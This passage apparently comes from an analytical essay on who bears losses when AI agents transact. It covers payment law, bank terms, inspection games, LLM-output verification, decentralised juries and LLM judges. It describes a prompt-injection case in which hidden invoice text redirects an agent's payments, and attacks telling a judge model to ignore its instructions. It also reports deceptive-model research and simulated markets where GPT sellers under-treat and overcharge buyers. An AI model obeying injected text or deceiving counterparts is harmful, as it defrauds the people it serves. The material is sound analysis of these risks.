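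Contract law, by contrast, binds the principal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. The retailer can't escape the deal by saying that only its software agreed. But if the seller won the contract by misrepresentation, the retailer can cancel it under general contract law and demand its money back.

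Courts have rarely had to decide what a program believed. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where programs had traded at roughly 250 times the market price, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer knew. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but the developer of a language model can't foresee what a seller will tell the model.

| Payment or rule | The agent had no authority | A seller deceived an authorised agent |
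|---|---|---|
| US bank transfer or debit card (consumers) | Bank bears most of the loss if told promptly | Customer bears the loss unless the seller repays it |
| US credit card | Cardholder loses at most $50 | Chargeback possible if the goods are missing or not as described |
| UK bank transfer | Bank refunds | Banks share the refund for a scam, but the rules don't say whether deceiving software counts |
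| EU reform agreed in 2025 | Provider refunds | Provider refunds if the fraudster posed as the provider |
| US contract law | Principal is usually not bound | Principal is bound but can cancel and claim from the seller |
| Ordinary x402 payment | No built-in refund | Refund only if the seller chooses |

Prompt injection fits neither category well. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank on 2 December 2026, describes a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to pay invoices, and the owner can reply that permission to pay known suppliers doesn't extend to a stranger's account. If the bank wins that argument, the owner can try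 to claim under the APP scheme, but its definition requires the fraudster to have deceived "a consumer", and in this case the fraudster deceived a program.

RUSI concludes that a payment made by a deceived agent may fall outside both forms of protection, one because the payment was authorised and the other because the fraudster deceived an agent rather than a person. A court might well treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its owner, as it presumably would if the fraudster had fooled a bookkeeper. The business won't know until somebody litigates or the regulator clarifies the rule. Adding a sentence to the definition would easily close the gap.

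### Banks put the loss on the customer

US banks have not waited for clarification. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) explains that, under terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, the bank may treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came directly from the customer. According to the new terms quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), the bank also doesn't screen what agents do, even when somebody has manipulated an agent's inputs. The bank's previous *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already treated everything a customer's human delegate did as authorised, including transactions the customer "did not want or intend".

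Federal law forbids banks from using their terms to remove a consumer's rights under Regulation E. The terms matter more to firms such as the retailer, because Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts.

Three other banks, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts in October 2026, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). Bank of America said its limits would stay until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to bear the losses their agents cause.

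On Calabresi's test, the customer is a poor choice to bear many of these losses. A shopper can set a spending limit and choose a reputable agent, but can't make a language model resist hidden instructions, which the developer can at least try to do. The bank that holds the fraudster's account is better placed than the customer to notice that the fraudster is collecting payments on other people's invoices. Demchak's argument is therefore strong for prompt injection, but weaker when the agent carried out a vague instruction sensibly or when a seller lied about something no agent could check.

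The banks' best defence is that they lack the information to prevent the loss. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) says that a bank may know what an agent spent without knowing what the shopper had authorised.

### Better records, and what they would settle

Six banks (NatWest, ING, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) asked for better evidence in a set of principles published on 22 September 2026. They warned that agents might steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection, and that customers don't know whom to turn to when something goes wrong. Their proposals include telling everyone in a transaction when an agent is involved and making the agent's decisions more transparent, according to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026),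 a Reuters story in The Express Tribune.

*Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the banks also want a record that an auditor could follow from the customer's instruction to the events after payment. They may have limited influence over the standards. *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* (Pizzolato, 2026) noted that payment companies and newer financial firms were already going ahead with their own.

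Aashis Luitel explains why such a record is hard to produce in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A customer tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the agent company can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The customer may have given the agent permission weeks earlier to check out, and the retailer sees only that this permission is still valid.

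Luitel proposes that the agent company sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task, and stating limits the customer has seen and approved. Other systems would check those limits before each action. AP2's mandates and receipts do much of this for purchases, but the protocol has no procedure for resolving disputes. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain agents to keep records of their actions in real time. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence connecting the records of different companies.

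The value of better records is disputed. GLEIF (2026), the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that proof of what an agent had authority to do is missing. GLEIF has an interest in that conclusion because its business is identification, but it is probably right about the shirt, since a record of the instruction not to buy, visible to everyone involved, would largely settle the dispute.

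In the translations example, a perfect record would show that the manager authorised the agent, the seller lied and the agent relied on the lie. Mastercard similarly distinguishes a payment that is technically authorised from one that reflects what the user intended. Even if everyone agreed on what happened, someone would still have to choose a rule for whether the retailer, its bank, the agent's developer or the seller's payment processor should pay when the seller can't be found.

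### Merchants and agent companies

Agent companies have mostly tried not to become parties to the transaction. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, it described ChatGPT as passing information between the user and the merchant, who remained responsible for the order. OpenAI's standard US terms in 2025 limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the customer's payments over the previous year, which would be $240 for a subscriber paying $20 a month. That exceeds the price of the translations, but the customer would first have to show that OpenAI was liable.

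Merchants fear that the loss will fall on them, since chargebacks already do. Jeff Otto of Riskified told Ionescu (2025) that merchants would be disproportionately exposed unless the industry cooperated. He said that at one large ticket seller, visitors sent by language models were 2.3 times as risky as those from Google searches. Riskified sells fraud prevention to merchants, and a figure from one ticket seller is weak evidence about shops in general.

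The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk staff at British online retailers. Only 41% were very confident in the rules on liability, and a quarter named liability and chargebacks for unauthorised agent purchases among their top three concerns. Although 58% believed agents had already bought from them, more than half of that group only suspected it. According to the report, none of the new payment schemes had handled a meaningful volume of agent purchases in the UK, so the survey mostly measures expectations.

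In April 2026, American Express took on some of the risk of purchases made by AI agents, launching what The Payments Association calls the first such protection from a card scheme. A card company is a more plausible insurer than a single merchant or shopper because it can spread losses over many customers and press merchants to deal honestly.

### Vetted marketplaces and open networks

A liable company can often reduce its losses most cheaply by choosing its members. A closed marketplace can check a seller's registration and bank account, delay its payouts and expel it, while an open network lets anyone with a wallet sell.

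AI assistants can recommend fraudulent shops when nobody vets the sellers. The shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after the retailer Next bought the brand. Fraudsters copied the site, and in June the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was recommending some of the copies to shoppers. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, argues that the industry has worked hard to verify buyers' agents but has done much less to verify sellers. It notes that PayPal automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants in AI shopping, treating membership as evidence of legitimacy. This approach keeps out a newly opened copycat site, but not a long-standing member that starts cheating.

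Vetting has drawbacks even when it works. In the earlier example, the marketplace reduced the cost of fraud from $10 per order to $3.70. If it has no serious rival, it can charge close to $10 and keep nearly all of the saving. It will also turn away honest sellers. A marketplace that earns a $10 commission on each order and has to refund $200 for every fraud loses money on any group of sellers in which more than one order in 20 is fraudulent. If one new seller in ten is a cheat and the marketplace can't tell which, its best option is to admit none of them.

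Companies can also cite safety to keep out competitors. Amazon has blocked purchases through Meta's Muse agent, as The Korea Daily notes. The banks that restricted agents stand to lose a lot from them even without fraud, because an agent could move a customer's idle money to an account that pays more. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and that paying 3% would cost them $47 billion a year. Their concern about liability may still be genuine, but banks with this much to lose shouldn't be the only judges of which agents are safe. Under the six banks' own principles, customers and merchants should be free to choose among services, and different systems should work together.

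Separating the guarantee from the marketplace would limit the damage to competition. A seller on an open network could buy cover from any of several insurers, and the retailer's agent would deal only with insured sellers. Insurers would still have to vet sellers, but an insurer that rejected good sellers would lose their business to its rivals.

### Sellers who can't be made to pay

If the translation seller is a wallet address with no name attached, the retailer's right to cancel the contract is worth nothing, because a court can't find the seller to collect the money. Even if the seller is a known firm in another country, enforcing a judgment would cost far more than the $200 at stake.

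Insolvent sellers are easy to find but can't pay. Suppose a company with $5,000 in the bank sells worthless translations to 1,000 retailers for a total of $200,000, and its owner spends that money before anyone complains. The retailers can recover at most $5 each. In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A seller that can lose only $5,000 will mostly ignore liability above that amount, so it has too little reason to be careful. Requiring sellers to carry insurance or post a deposit would help, but it would exclude honest sellers with little money, as stakes do.

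The law can instead make a company that is easier to reach liable, such as the payment processor. In x402, the nearest equivalent is the facilitator. If Coinbase, as a facilitator, had to refund cheated buyers in full, refunding one average payment of 26 cents would use up the fees from 260 payments, at a tenth of a cent each. It would have to charge more, vet sellers or demand deposits from them. Sellers who objected could move to a facilitator in another country or run their own.

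## Whether anyone can check what was delivered

A facilitator that had to refund cheated buyers would first need to know which sellers had cheated. The other remedies also depend on detecting cheating. A stake deters fraud only if somebody is likely to expose the false claim, and escrow can return the money only after a verdict. A rating is useful only if the customer can tell good work from bad, and a court needs evidence of a breach. People who disagree about these remedies often have different goods in mind. A firm that buys sorted data can test what arrives, so it may find stakes and escrow sufficient, but a firm that buys legal advice may see little use in either.

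As the escrow examples showed, a program can test a sorted list outright, but a translation needs a competent judge. If a seller has promised to run a particular AI model on a set of documents, the buyer can have someone repeat the computation. Some promises, such as deleting the retailer's files afterwards, leave nothing to examine.

### Why some cheating survives inspection

Suppose a check costs the retailer $10 and always reveals worthless translations. A seller that is caught refunds the $200 and forfeits its $60 stake to the retailer. After costs, the two sides end up with:

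| | Retailer checks | Retailer doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers good work | Seller +$50, retailer +$40 | Seller +$50, retailer +$50 |
| Seller delivers rubbish | Seller −$80, retailer +$50 | Seller +$180, retailer −$200 |

Game theorists call this an inspection game. If sellers never cheated, the retailer would stop checking to save its $10, and cheating would become profitable again. If the retailer always checked, sellers would stop cheating and the checks would be wasted. In the only equilibrium, the retailer checks some of the time and sellers cheat some of the time, both unpredictably.

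Cheating gains the seller $130 but costs it $260 if the retailer checks, so the seller is indifferent between cheating and delivering honestly when the retailer checks half the orders. A check costs the retailer $10 and recovers $260 if the seller has cheated, so the retailer is indifferent between checking and not checking when the seller cheats on one order in 26, or about 3.8%. In equilibrium, the retailer checks and the seller cheats at these rates on average.

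Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so if fraud became more profitable, the retailer would check more often but sellers would cheat at the same rate. Cheaper checks would reduce that rate, to about 0.4% at $1 a check, while giving the $60 stake to the platform instead of the retailer would raise it to 5%.

The retailer can do better by committing in advance, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls leadership. If it announces that it will check 51% of orders and cannot back out, sellers do best by never cheating, and the retailer's average gain rises from about $40.40 to $44.90 per order. But once sellers are honest, checks find nothing, so a retailer that could skip them would, and an announcement alone is not credible. A contract could solve this by collecting $5.10 with each order and drawing a random number after delivery to decide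 whether to pay an inspector.

*Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a continuing relationship in which the inspector can't commit to an inspection plan. Inspecting on a regular schedule then works best, though the inspector would do better if it could commit to random inspections.

Reading a sample is usually enough to catch gibberish. A seller that sent gibberish for only 50 of the 1,000 files would save about $6.50, and a reader who opened ten files at random would have a 40% chance of catching it. With $260 at risk, a 2.5% chance of being caught would be enough to deter the seller. Inspection does little to ensure that the seller does the second review. At the 2% chance of exposure assumed earlier, skipping the review saves $40 and puts an average of only $5.20 at risk, even if every order is checked.

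### Running the work again

Suppose a seller promises to translate with a particular downloadable AI model but could save $40 by substituting a cheaper one. If the seller would lose $260 if caught, rerunning a random one in six orders on the promised model is enough to make the substitution unprofitable. ERC-8004's validation registry is meant to record the results of such checks.

Conventional programs usually give the same output every time, so a checker only has to compare results. Language models often give different outputs for the same input, even when they are set to pick the most probable next word at every step. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, and Willison quotes Thinking Machines Lab's finding that this varying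 load is the main cause of the differences. A tiny difference can change one word, which then changes the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs of one model produced 80 different outputs.

The checker could compare meanings instead. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that repeated runs differed in exact wording about 1% to 7% of the time but agreed in meaning more than 99% of the time, as judged by a language model. Comparing meanings is good enough for checking an answer, but it wouldn't expose a seller whose cheaper model usually gives the same answers.

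Karvonen and colleagues developed a stricter test. The seller and the checker share a random seed, the number that fixes every random choice made while generating text. The checker runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model to see which token (a word or part of one) the copy would have chosen at each position. With an honest seller, more than 98% of tokens match. The method distinguished a compressed model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It also takes fairly little computation, because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can write it.

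This kind of substitution is a practical concern. Karvonen and colleagues note that some companies offering the Kimi K2 model reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version on a rough measure of tool use, whether because of errors or cost-cutting. But on one of the models studied, the test couldn't detect the smallest deviation when honest sellers might be using either of two types of graphics processor, because normal variation hid it. Whoever runs the test also needs their own copy of the model, which the owners of closed models don't give out.

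Another approach is to remove the variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that writes text at normal speed, recalculates it under fixed conditions before releasing it, and corrects any mismatch.

### Getting a verdict into a contract

The result of even a conclusive check has to reach the contract that holds the money. Many computers on a blockchain run each contract separately and must all get the same result, so a contract can use only data that the blockchain records. It has no access to a file on the retailer's server or to a Polish speaker's judgment. Somebody has to report the answer, and the contract can't verify the report. Programmers call a service that supplies such facts an oracle.

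*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes UMA, an oracle used by the betting site Polymarket. Whoever reports a fact to UMA posts a bond, and a period for challenges begins. If nobody challenges the report, the contract treats it as true. If somebody does, the holders of UMA's token vote, and those who hold more tokens get more votes.

By late October 2025, users had disputed 558 of about 140,600 Polymarket events, or 0.4%. So few disputes are easy to administer, but bettors have money on both sides of every question, which gives them good reason to watch for false reports. On the translation order, only the retailer would watch, and it would face the inspection game again. If it didn't read the files in time, a false report of delivery would become official.

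Votes can also go wrong when the question is vague or one voter has a large share of the votes. Bettors wagered more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Voters chose "No", and many bettors objected. According to Schuh (2026) in *Accord*, someone with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market in March 2025.

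### Juries that are paid to agree

Kleros, a dispute service on Ethereum, uses small random juries instead of a general vote. People deposit its token to become eligible, and a larger deposit gives a better chance of selection. Jurors read the evidence and vote. Those who vote with the majority share the fees and the deposits the others lose. The penalties exist because jurors paid a fixed fee could vote at random without reading anything, as *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* (2022) points out. The designers hope that the truth is a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

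Schuh's Accord is a similar design for the Solana blockchain. In its worked example, a client and a developer dispute a $2,000 job, and three jurors, paid $5 each, decide the case. A juror on the losing side forfeits 200 units of their deposit. The case takes about four days and costs $15, which is tolerable for a $200 dispute but impractical for one over 26 cents.

If a jury reviews every order and errs equally often in both directions, it must be right at least 78% of the time. Otherwise, by the same reasoning as for false challenges, no stake on the translation order can both deter cheats and leave honest sellers a profit.

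If each juror is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a jury of three is right 78% of the time. Accord's largest appeal panel, with 31 jurors, would be right 99% of the time. But if misleading evidence leaves each juror right only 40% of the time, a jury of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of 31 only 13%. A convincing fake log of the second review could mislead jurors that much, and an appeal to a larger panel would then make a wrong verdict more likely.

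Jurors can also be bribed. If two of three jurors take bribes, they form the majority, so they keep their deposits and collect the fees as well. Appeals are the main defence, because the final verdict determines who gets paid in every round. Secret ballots give limited protection, since an Accord juror can prove to a briber how they voted. Schuh advises using the system only for disputes worth less than it would cost to control the verdict.

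Kleros has settled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. In 2020, *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* noted that nobody had measured its error rate, so the claim that its jurors converge on the truth was only a conjecture. Kleros reports 235 disputes in 2025 in its court for contested registry entries, and satisfied customers at a financial company that sends it cases, but neither the number of disputes nor customer satisfaction measures how accurate its rulings are.

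### Paying for reports nobody can verify

Paying jurors to agree with each other can penalize an honest one. If almost all deliveries are good, a juror who finds a bad one may still expect the others to say "good", and will earn more by saying it too. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed a better formula, called peer prediction, which treats each report as a forecast of another reviewer's report and pays for the forecast's accuracy.

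Suppose half of all deliveries are good, and two reviewers each judge a delivery correctly 80% of the time. A reviewer who finds a delivery good should expect the other to agree with a probability of 68%. The system calculates this forecast from the first reviewer's report and pays that reviewer $1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If the other reviewer also reports "good", the error is 0.32 and the pay is about 90 cents. If the other reports "bad", the error is 0.68 and the pay is about 54 cents. On average, an honest report earns 78 cents and a false one 65 cents. When good deliveries are common, reporting "bad" only lowers the forecast that the other will report "good", perhaps from 90% to 60%, so a reviewer can report "bad" without having to predict that the other will too.

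The method therefore makes honesty an equilibrium even though nobody ever learns the truth. But the extra pay for agreement has to make the work worthwhile. In this example, reading the files raises the chance of agreement from 50% to 68%, so if reading costs a reviewer $5, agreement has to pay about $28 more than disagreement.

The method also has worse equilibria. If both reviewers write "good" without reading anything, each earns 90 cents, more than they would by being honest, and neither gains by changing alone. They could also agree to base their reports on something irrelevant, such as whether the order number is even. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) lists such uninformative equilibria as a basic weakness of the method. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) offers a modified formula under which the honest equilibrium pays more than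 any other, although reviewers still have to settle on it.

People have reached the bad equilibria in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple version of the game. Workers paid by peer prediction told the truth less often than workers who had no financial reason to be honest, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on false reports.

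Language models may behave differently. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction, scoring a model's answer by how much it helped a second model predict the answers of others. When they used these scores as the reward to train a model that had been made deceptive, it regained most of its lost truthfulness. The predicting model had about a sixtieth as many parameters. They proved that no participant gains by lying alone, but several might still gain by lying together. Peer prediction also needs reviewers to have seen something related to the truth, so it can't reveal a skipped review that left no trace.

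### Language models as judges

A language model can read all 1,000 translations for far less than a jury would charge. Wen and colleagues had five models decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had already settled. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with the voters in 89.6% of cases, and the worst in 71.4%. But the voters may have been wrong, and the models had web access and were only told to ignore anything published after the decision. The comparison also doesn't show how often a model would have agreed with the voters by always choosing the more common outcome.

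That omission can matter a great deal. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, written entirely by people from Kleros, tested models on 99 real disputes between customers and a cryptocurrency exchange. ChatGPT 5.5 sided with the customer three times and Claude Opus 4.7 14 times, which was closer to the human jurors. The next version, Claude Opus 4.8, reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88.9% of cases, only slightly more than the 86% that a judge would have matched by always siding with the company. Ten of the 11 changed verdicts went against the customer, because the newer model required more proof from the complainant.

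Nobody established who deserved to win these cases. If the 14 customers were right and ChatGPT's three were among them, ChatGPT would have caught 21% of the wrongs. Deterring the translation seller would then take a stake of about $407 instead of $60. A company that writes the contract can choose the model that suits it, and a model update can change the odds without either side doing anything.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two responses, as already marked by people. The researchers then added irrelevant cues, such as attractive formatting or a claim that most people preferred the worse response. All the models tested are old by now.

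| Judge | Right without misleading cues | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Right with misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 81.8% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 78.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 80.4% | 12.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 47.6% |

The middle column, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise, exaggerates the damage to the better judges, because many of their wrong verdicts became right at the same time. The last column, calculated from the changes in both directions, shows four judges close to the 78% that the translation order requires. Some cues were much stronger than others, with formatting overturning 22% of Claude's correct verdicts and invented authorities only 3%.

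Besides improving its formatting, a dishonest seller can attack the judge. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes attacks that give the judge an order, such as to ignore its instructions and output a score, from those that distract it with misleading context. Filters can recognise the orders by their wording, but detecting misleading context requires comparing the verdicts of several models. Attacks worked considerably better through the judge's own instructions than through the material it was judging. This is somewhat reassuring because a seller normally controls only the material.

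The seller could also produce its translations with the same model that will judge them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that models favour their own output. A small judge model may be especially easy to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found that judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, although the team's peer-prediction scores still worked when the size gap was more than 100-fold.

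The Kleros paper recommends panels of models. A panel would dilute any one model's leanings, but the jury arithmetic applies only if the models' mistakes are independent. If the models share a weakness, even thirty of them could all make the same mistake.

### What evidence would settle it

When a program can test the goods, it is still unclear whether goods that pass are what the buyer wanted. Buyers can find out by comparing test results with later complaints. For AI computation, the most useful evidence would come from a trial in which sellers used varied hardware and some tried to evade the check. If honest sellers rarely failed and cheats rarely passed, repeating a random sample of the computations would be enough to verify work from any model the checker can run.

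Judges of translations and designs need to be tested on work of known quality. Researchers could mix such work into real disputes, let dishonest sellers tailor their deliveries to the judge, and count how often the judge rejects good work and accepts bad work. A judge that still scored well above 78% would make stakes and escrow workable on terms like those of the translation order. A judge that was right 60% of the time would be too inaccurate to settle a single order but could still support a reputation system, because it would reject about 40 of an honest seller's 100 orders and 60 of a cheat's, which is enough to tell them apart.

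The second review is worth its $40 only if reviewed translations contain measurably fewer errors. If they do, the retailer can pay for a low error count and stop asking how the seller achieved it. The retailer could also buy the review separately and plant 20 mistakes in the files. A reviewer who reported none of them plainly didn't read the files. No similar test works for a promise to keep the retailer's unreleased products secret, so the retailer has to withhold that information or have the seller process it on attested hardware.

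## Whether penalties and liability change what agents do

A reliable inspector deters the translation seller only if the risk of getting caught changes what its agent does. The earlier calculations, such as the $60 stake, assume that the seller compares the profit from honesty with the profit from cheating and picks the larger. A language-model agent may never make that comparison. It may describe the work honestly because its training favours honesty, or invent a reviewer because it was instructed to win the order. Three research teams have tested how agents respond to penalties and similar rules in simulated markets. In all three studies, a few sentences seem to have changed sellers' conduct more than any penalty did.

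### Paying for a treatment the buyer can't judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for credence goods in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays every buyer and seller. Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the sellers can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the seller $2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs $6 and solves both kinds. Solving the problem is worth $10 to the buyer. Four sellers post their prices for both treatments, and each buyer then either picks a seller or stays out of the market and gets $1.60.

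A seller can under-treat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, over-treat by giving the expensive treatment for a small problem, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. With no rules, a seller that wants only money gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth $5 on average. Prices are in whole dollars, so a buyer who foresees this will pay at most $3.

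Erlei and Meub compared this free market with two rules. Under "verifiability", buyers can see which treatment they received, so the seller has to charge the price it posted for that treatment. Buyers can then protect themselves by choosing a seller that earns the same margin on both treatments. A seller that charges $3 and $7, for example, earns $1 either way, so it has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Under "liability", the seller has to solve the buyer's problem but can still overcharge. In theory, either rule raises the market's total income from $12 to $24 a round.

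The sellers' objectives also varied. Some sellers had none beyond the description of the game, and some were told to maximise their own payoff. Others were told "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B" (the buyer), or to maximise the two sides' total payoff. With three sets of rules and four options for the objective, there were 12 combinations, and each ran in 50 single-round markets, for a total of 600.

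In the free market, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those maximising the total payoff. This was wise when sellers had no objective, because those sellers asked for $5 and $8 on average and always planned to under-treat and overcharge. Each buyer would have lost $3 on average by buying from them. But buyers also avoided the fair sellers, who would have treated most of them honestly.

Verifiability didn't work as the theory predicts. Sellers maximising their own payoff asked for $5 for the cheap treatment and $9 for the expensive one, which gave them equal margins, and no buyer came. Sellers with no objective asked for $4 and $7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every buyer came. A buyer who gets the cheap treatment for $4 gains $1 on average, which is less than they would gain by staying out. The buyers seem to have responded to the low prices and ignored the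 margins. The sellers with equal margins often planned to under-treat anyway, so avoiding them probably did buyers no harm.

With liability, every buyer returned to the market, whatever the sellers' objective, but the terms were poor. Sellers with no objective and those maximising their own payoff charged $8 for either treatment, rather than the predicted $5. At $8, a buyer gains $2, only 40 cents more than by staying out, and the seller earns $4 on average.

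This is good evidence that buyers return once somebody removes the risk, but it tells us little about deterrence, because the program prevented liable sellers from under-treating. Under real liability, a seller can cheat and may be penalized afterward. The simulated rule is closer to a guarantee that never fails. Sellers without regard for the buyer kept overcharging, which the rule still allowed.

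### Sixteen rounds with the same sellers

Erlei and Meub then ran longer markets of 16 rounds, without the liability rule and with 15 markets for each combination. In half of the combinations, buyers could recognise each seller and remember how it had treated them. They couldn't see how it had treated other buyers, so this was the weak, private kind of reputation. Everyone knew when the game would end. A seller has no reputation to protect in the last round, so buyers should expect fraud then, whatever happens in round 15. Sellers therefore have no incentive to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

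Prices fell as sellers competed, and most buyers soon entered the market. The table shows how often sellers under-treated a big problem. The first row comes from an experiment that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter published in 2011, in which people played almost the same game.

| Sellers | Neither | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
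| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

People cheated less under either rule and least under both. GPT-5.1's behaviour depended almost entirely on one sentence in its instructions. Overcharging followed much the same pattern, although fair sellers still overcharged 21% of the time when buyers could recognise them but couldn't verify the treatment.

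The effects on income are harder to interpret. When sellers maximised their own payoff in the free market, the four buyers together earned $55 over 16 rounds if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out. When sellers had no objective, the effect reversed, and buyers earned $184 with reputation and $103 without it.

Sellers' conduct can't explain the gap between $55 and $160. The sellers maximising their own payoff under-treated every big problem with or without reputation, and buyers paid nearly the same price, $4.11 with reputation and $3.95 without. At those prices, if half of the problems were big, buyers should have earned about $67 with reputation and $79 without. Perhaps the buyers in the case without reputation happened to have more small problems, which the cheap treatment solves. The gap is only weak evidence that reputation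 harms buyers.

The same doubt applies to the finding that verifiability lowered total income. Erlei and Meub report that income fell from $14.60 to $8.04 a round when sellers had no objective and no reputation. But assuming a 50% chance of a big problem, their trading and fraud rates imply a small rise, from about $10.70 to $11.90. The figures on conduct are more reliable, and they show that neither rule made these sellers much more honest.

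Competition was also harsher among the agents than among people. Each seller that made any sales in a round served about three of the four buyers, compared with one or two in the human experiment. A dishonest agent that posts the lowest price can therefore reach most of the market in a single round. In the free market, people paid $5.35 on average, while agents buying from sellers with no objective paid $4.66, which partly made up for the fraud.

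### Who would tell an agent to be fair?

Instructing sellers to be fair is expensive for their owners. In the free market without reputation, sellers given no objective earned about $2.04 each per round, while fair sellers roughly broke even and those told to maximise the total payoff lost 82 cents. Fair sellers were also wasteful, giving the expensive treatment for 25% to 39% of small problems.

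Verifiability changed that comparison. When buyers had it without reputation, a fair seller earned 85 cents a round, a seller with no objective 69 cents, and one maximising its own payoff 54 cents. Fair sellers also earned the most when buyers had both protections. The rule did little to make selfish agents honest, but it made fairness the more profitable instruction for an owner to write. That may be more useful, because owners can change instructions between orders.

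In the free market, fair sellers might still profit if buyers could see the instructions given to the sellers' agents. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment with people in the same kind of market. Sellers who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model whose objective customers could read. The gains vanished when sellers could obscure the objective, according to a summary in *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services. The owner of a translation agency could use attested hardware to prove what its agent's instructions say, with the cost and weaknesses described earlier.

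### Warrants that no seller seems to have lost

Lei and colleagues tested warrants in a simulated shop called TruthMarketTwin, using OpenAI's older GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. A good product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a poor one costs $2 and sells for $3. The platform fixes both selling prices. Buyers value a good product at $12 and a poor one at $4, and learn the quality only after paying. A seller can warrant a product by staking $8 on the claim that it is good. A buyer can pay $1 to challenge that claim and wins the stake if it was false.

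| What happens | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Good product, sold as good | +$4 | +$4 |
| Poor product, sold as poor | +$1 | +$1 |
| Poor product, sold as good | +$6 | −$4 |
| The same under warrant, after a successful challenge | −$2 | +$3 |

Lei and colleagues calculate that lying about a product sold under warranty stops paying once buyers challenge more than a quarter of such lies, but this threshold applies to a single product. Each seller has $18 a round for production, enough for nine poor products or only four good ones. Nine unchallenged counterfeits earn $54, while an honest seller can earn at most $17. Buyers would therefore have to challenge slightly more than half of the counterfeits sold under warranty for honesty to earn more over a whole round.

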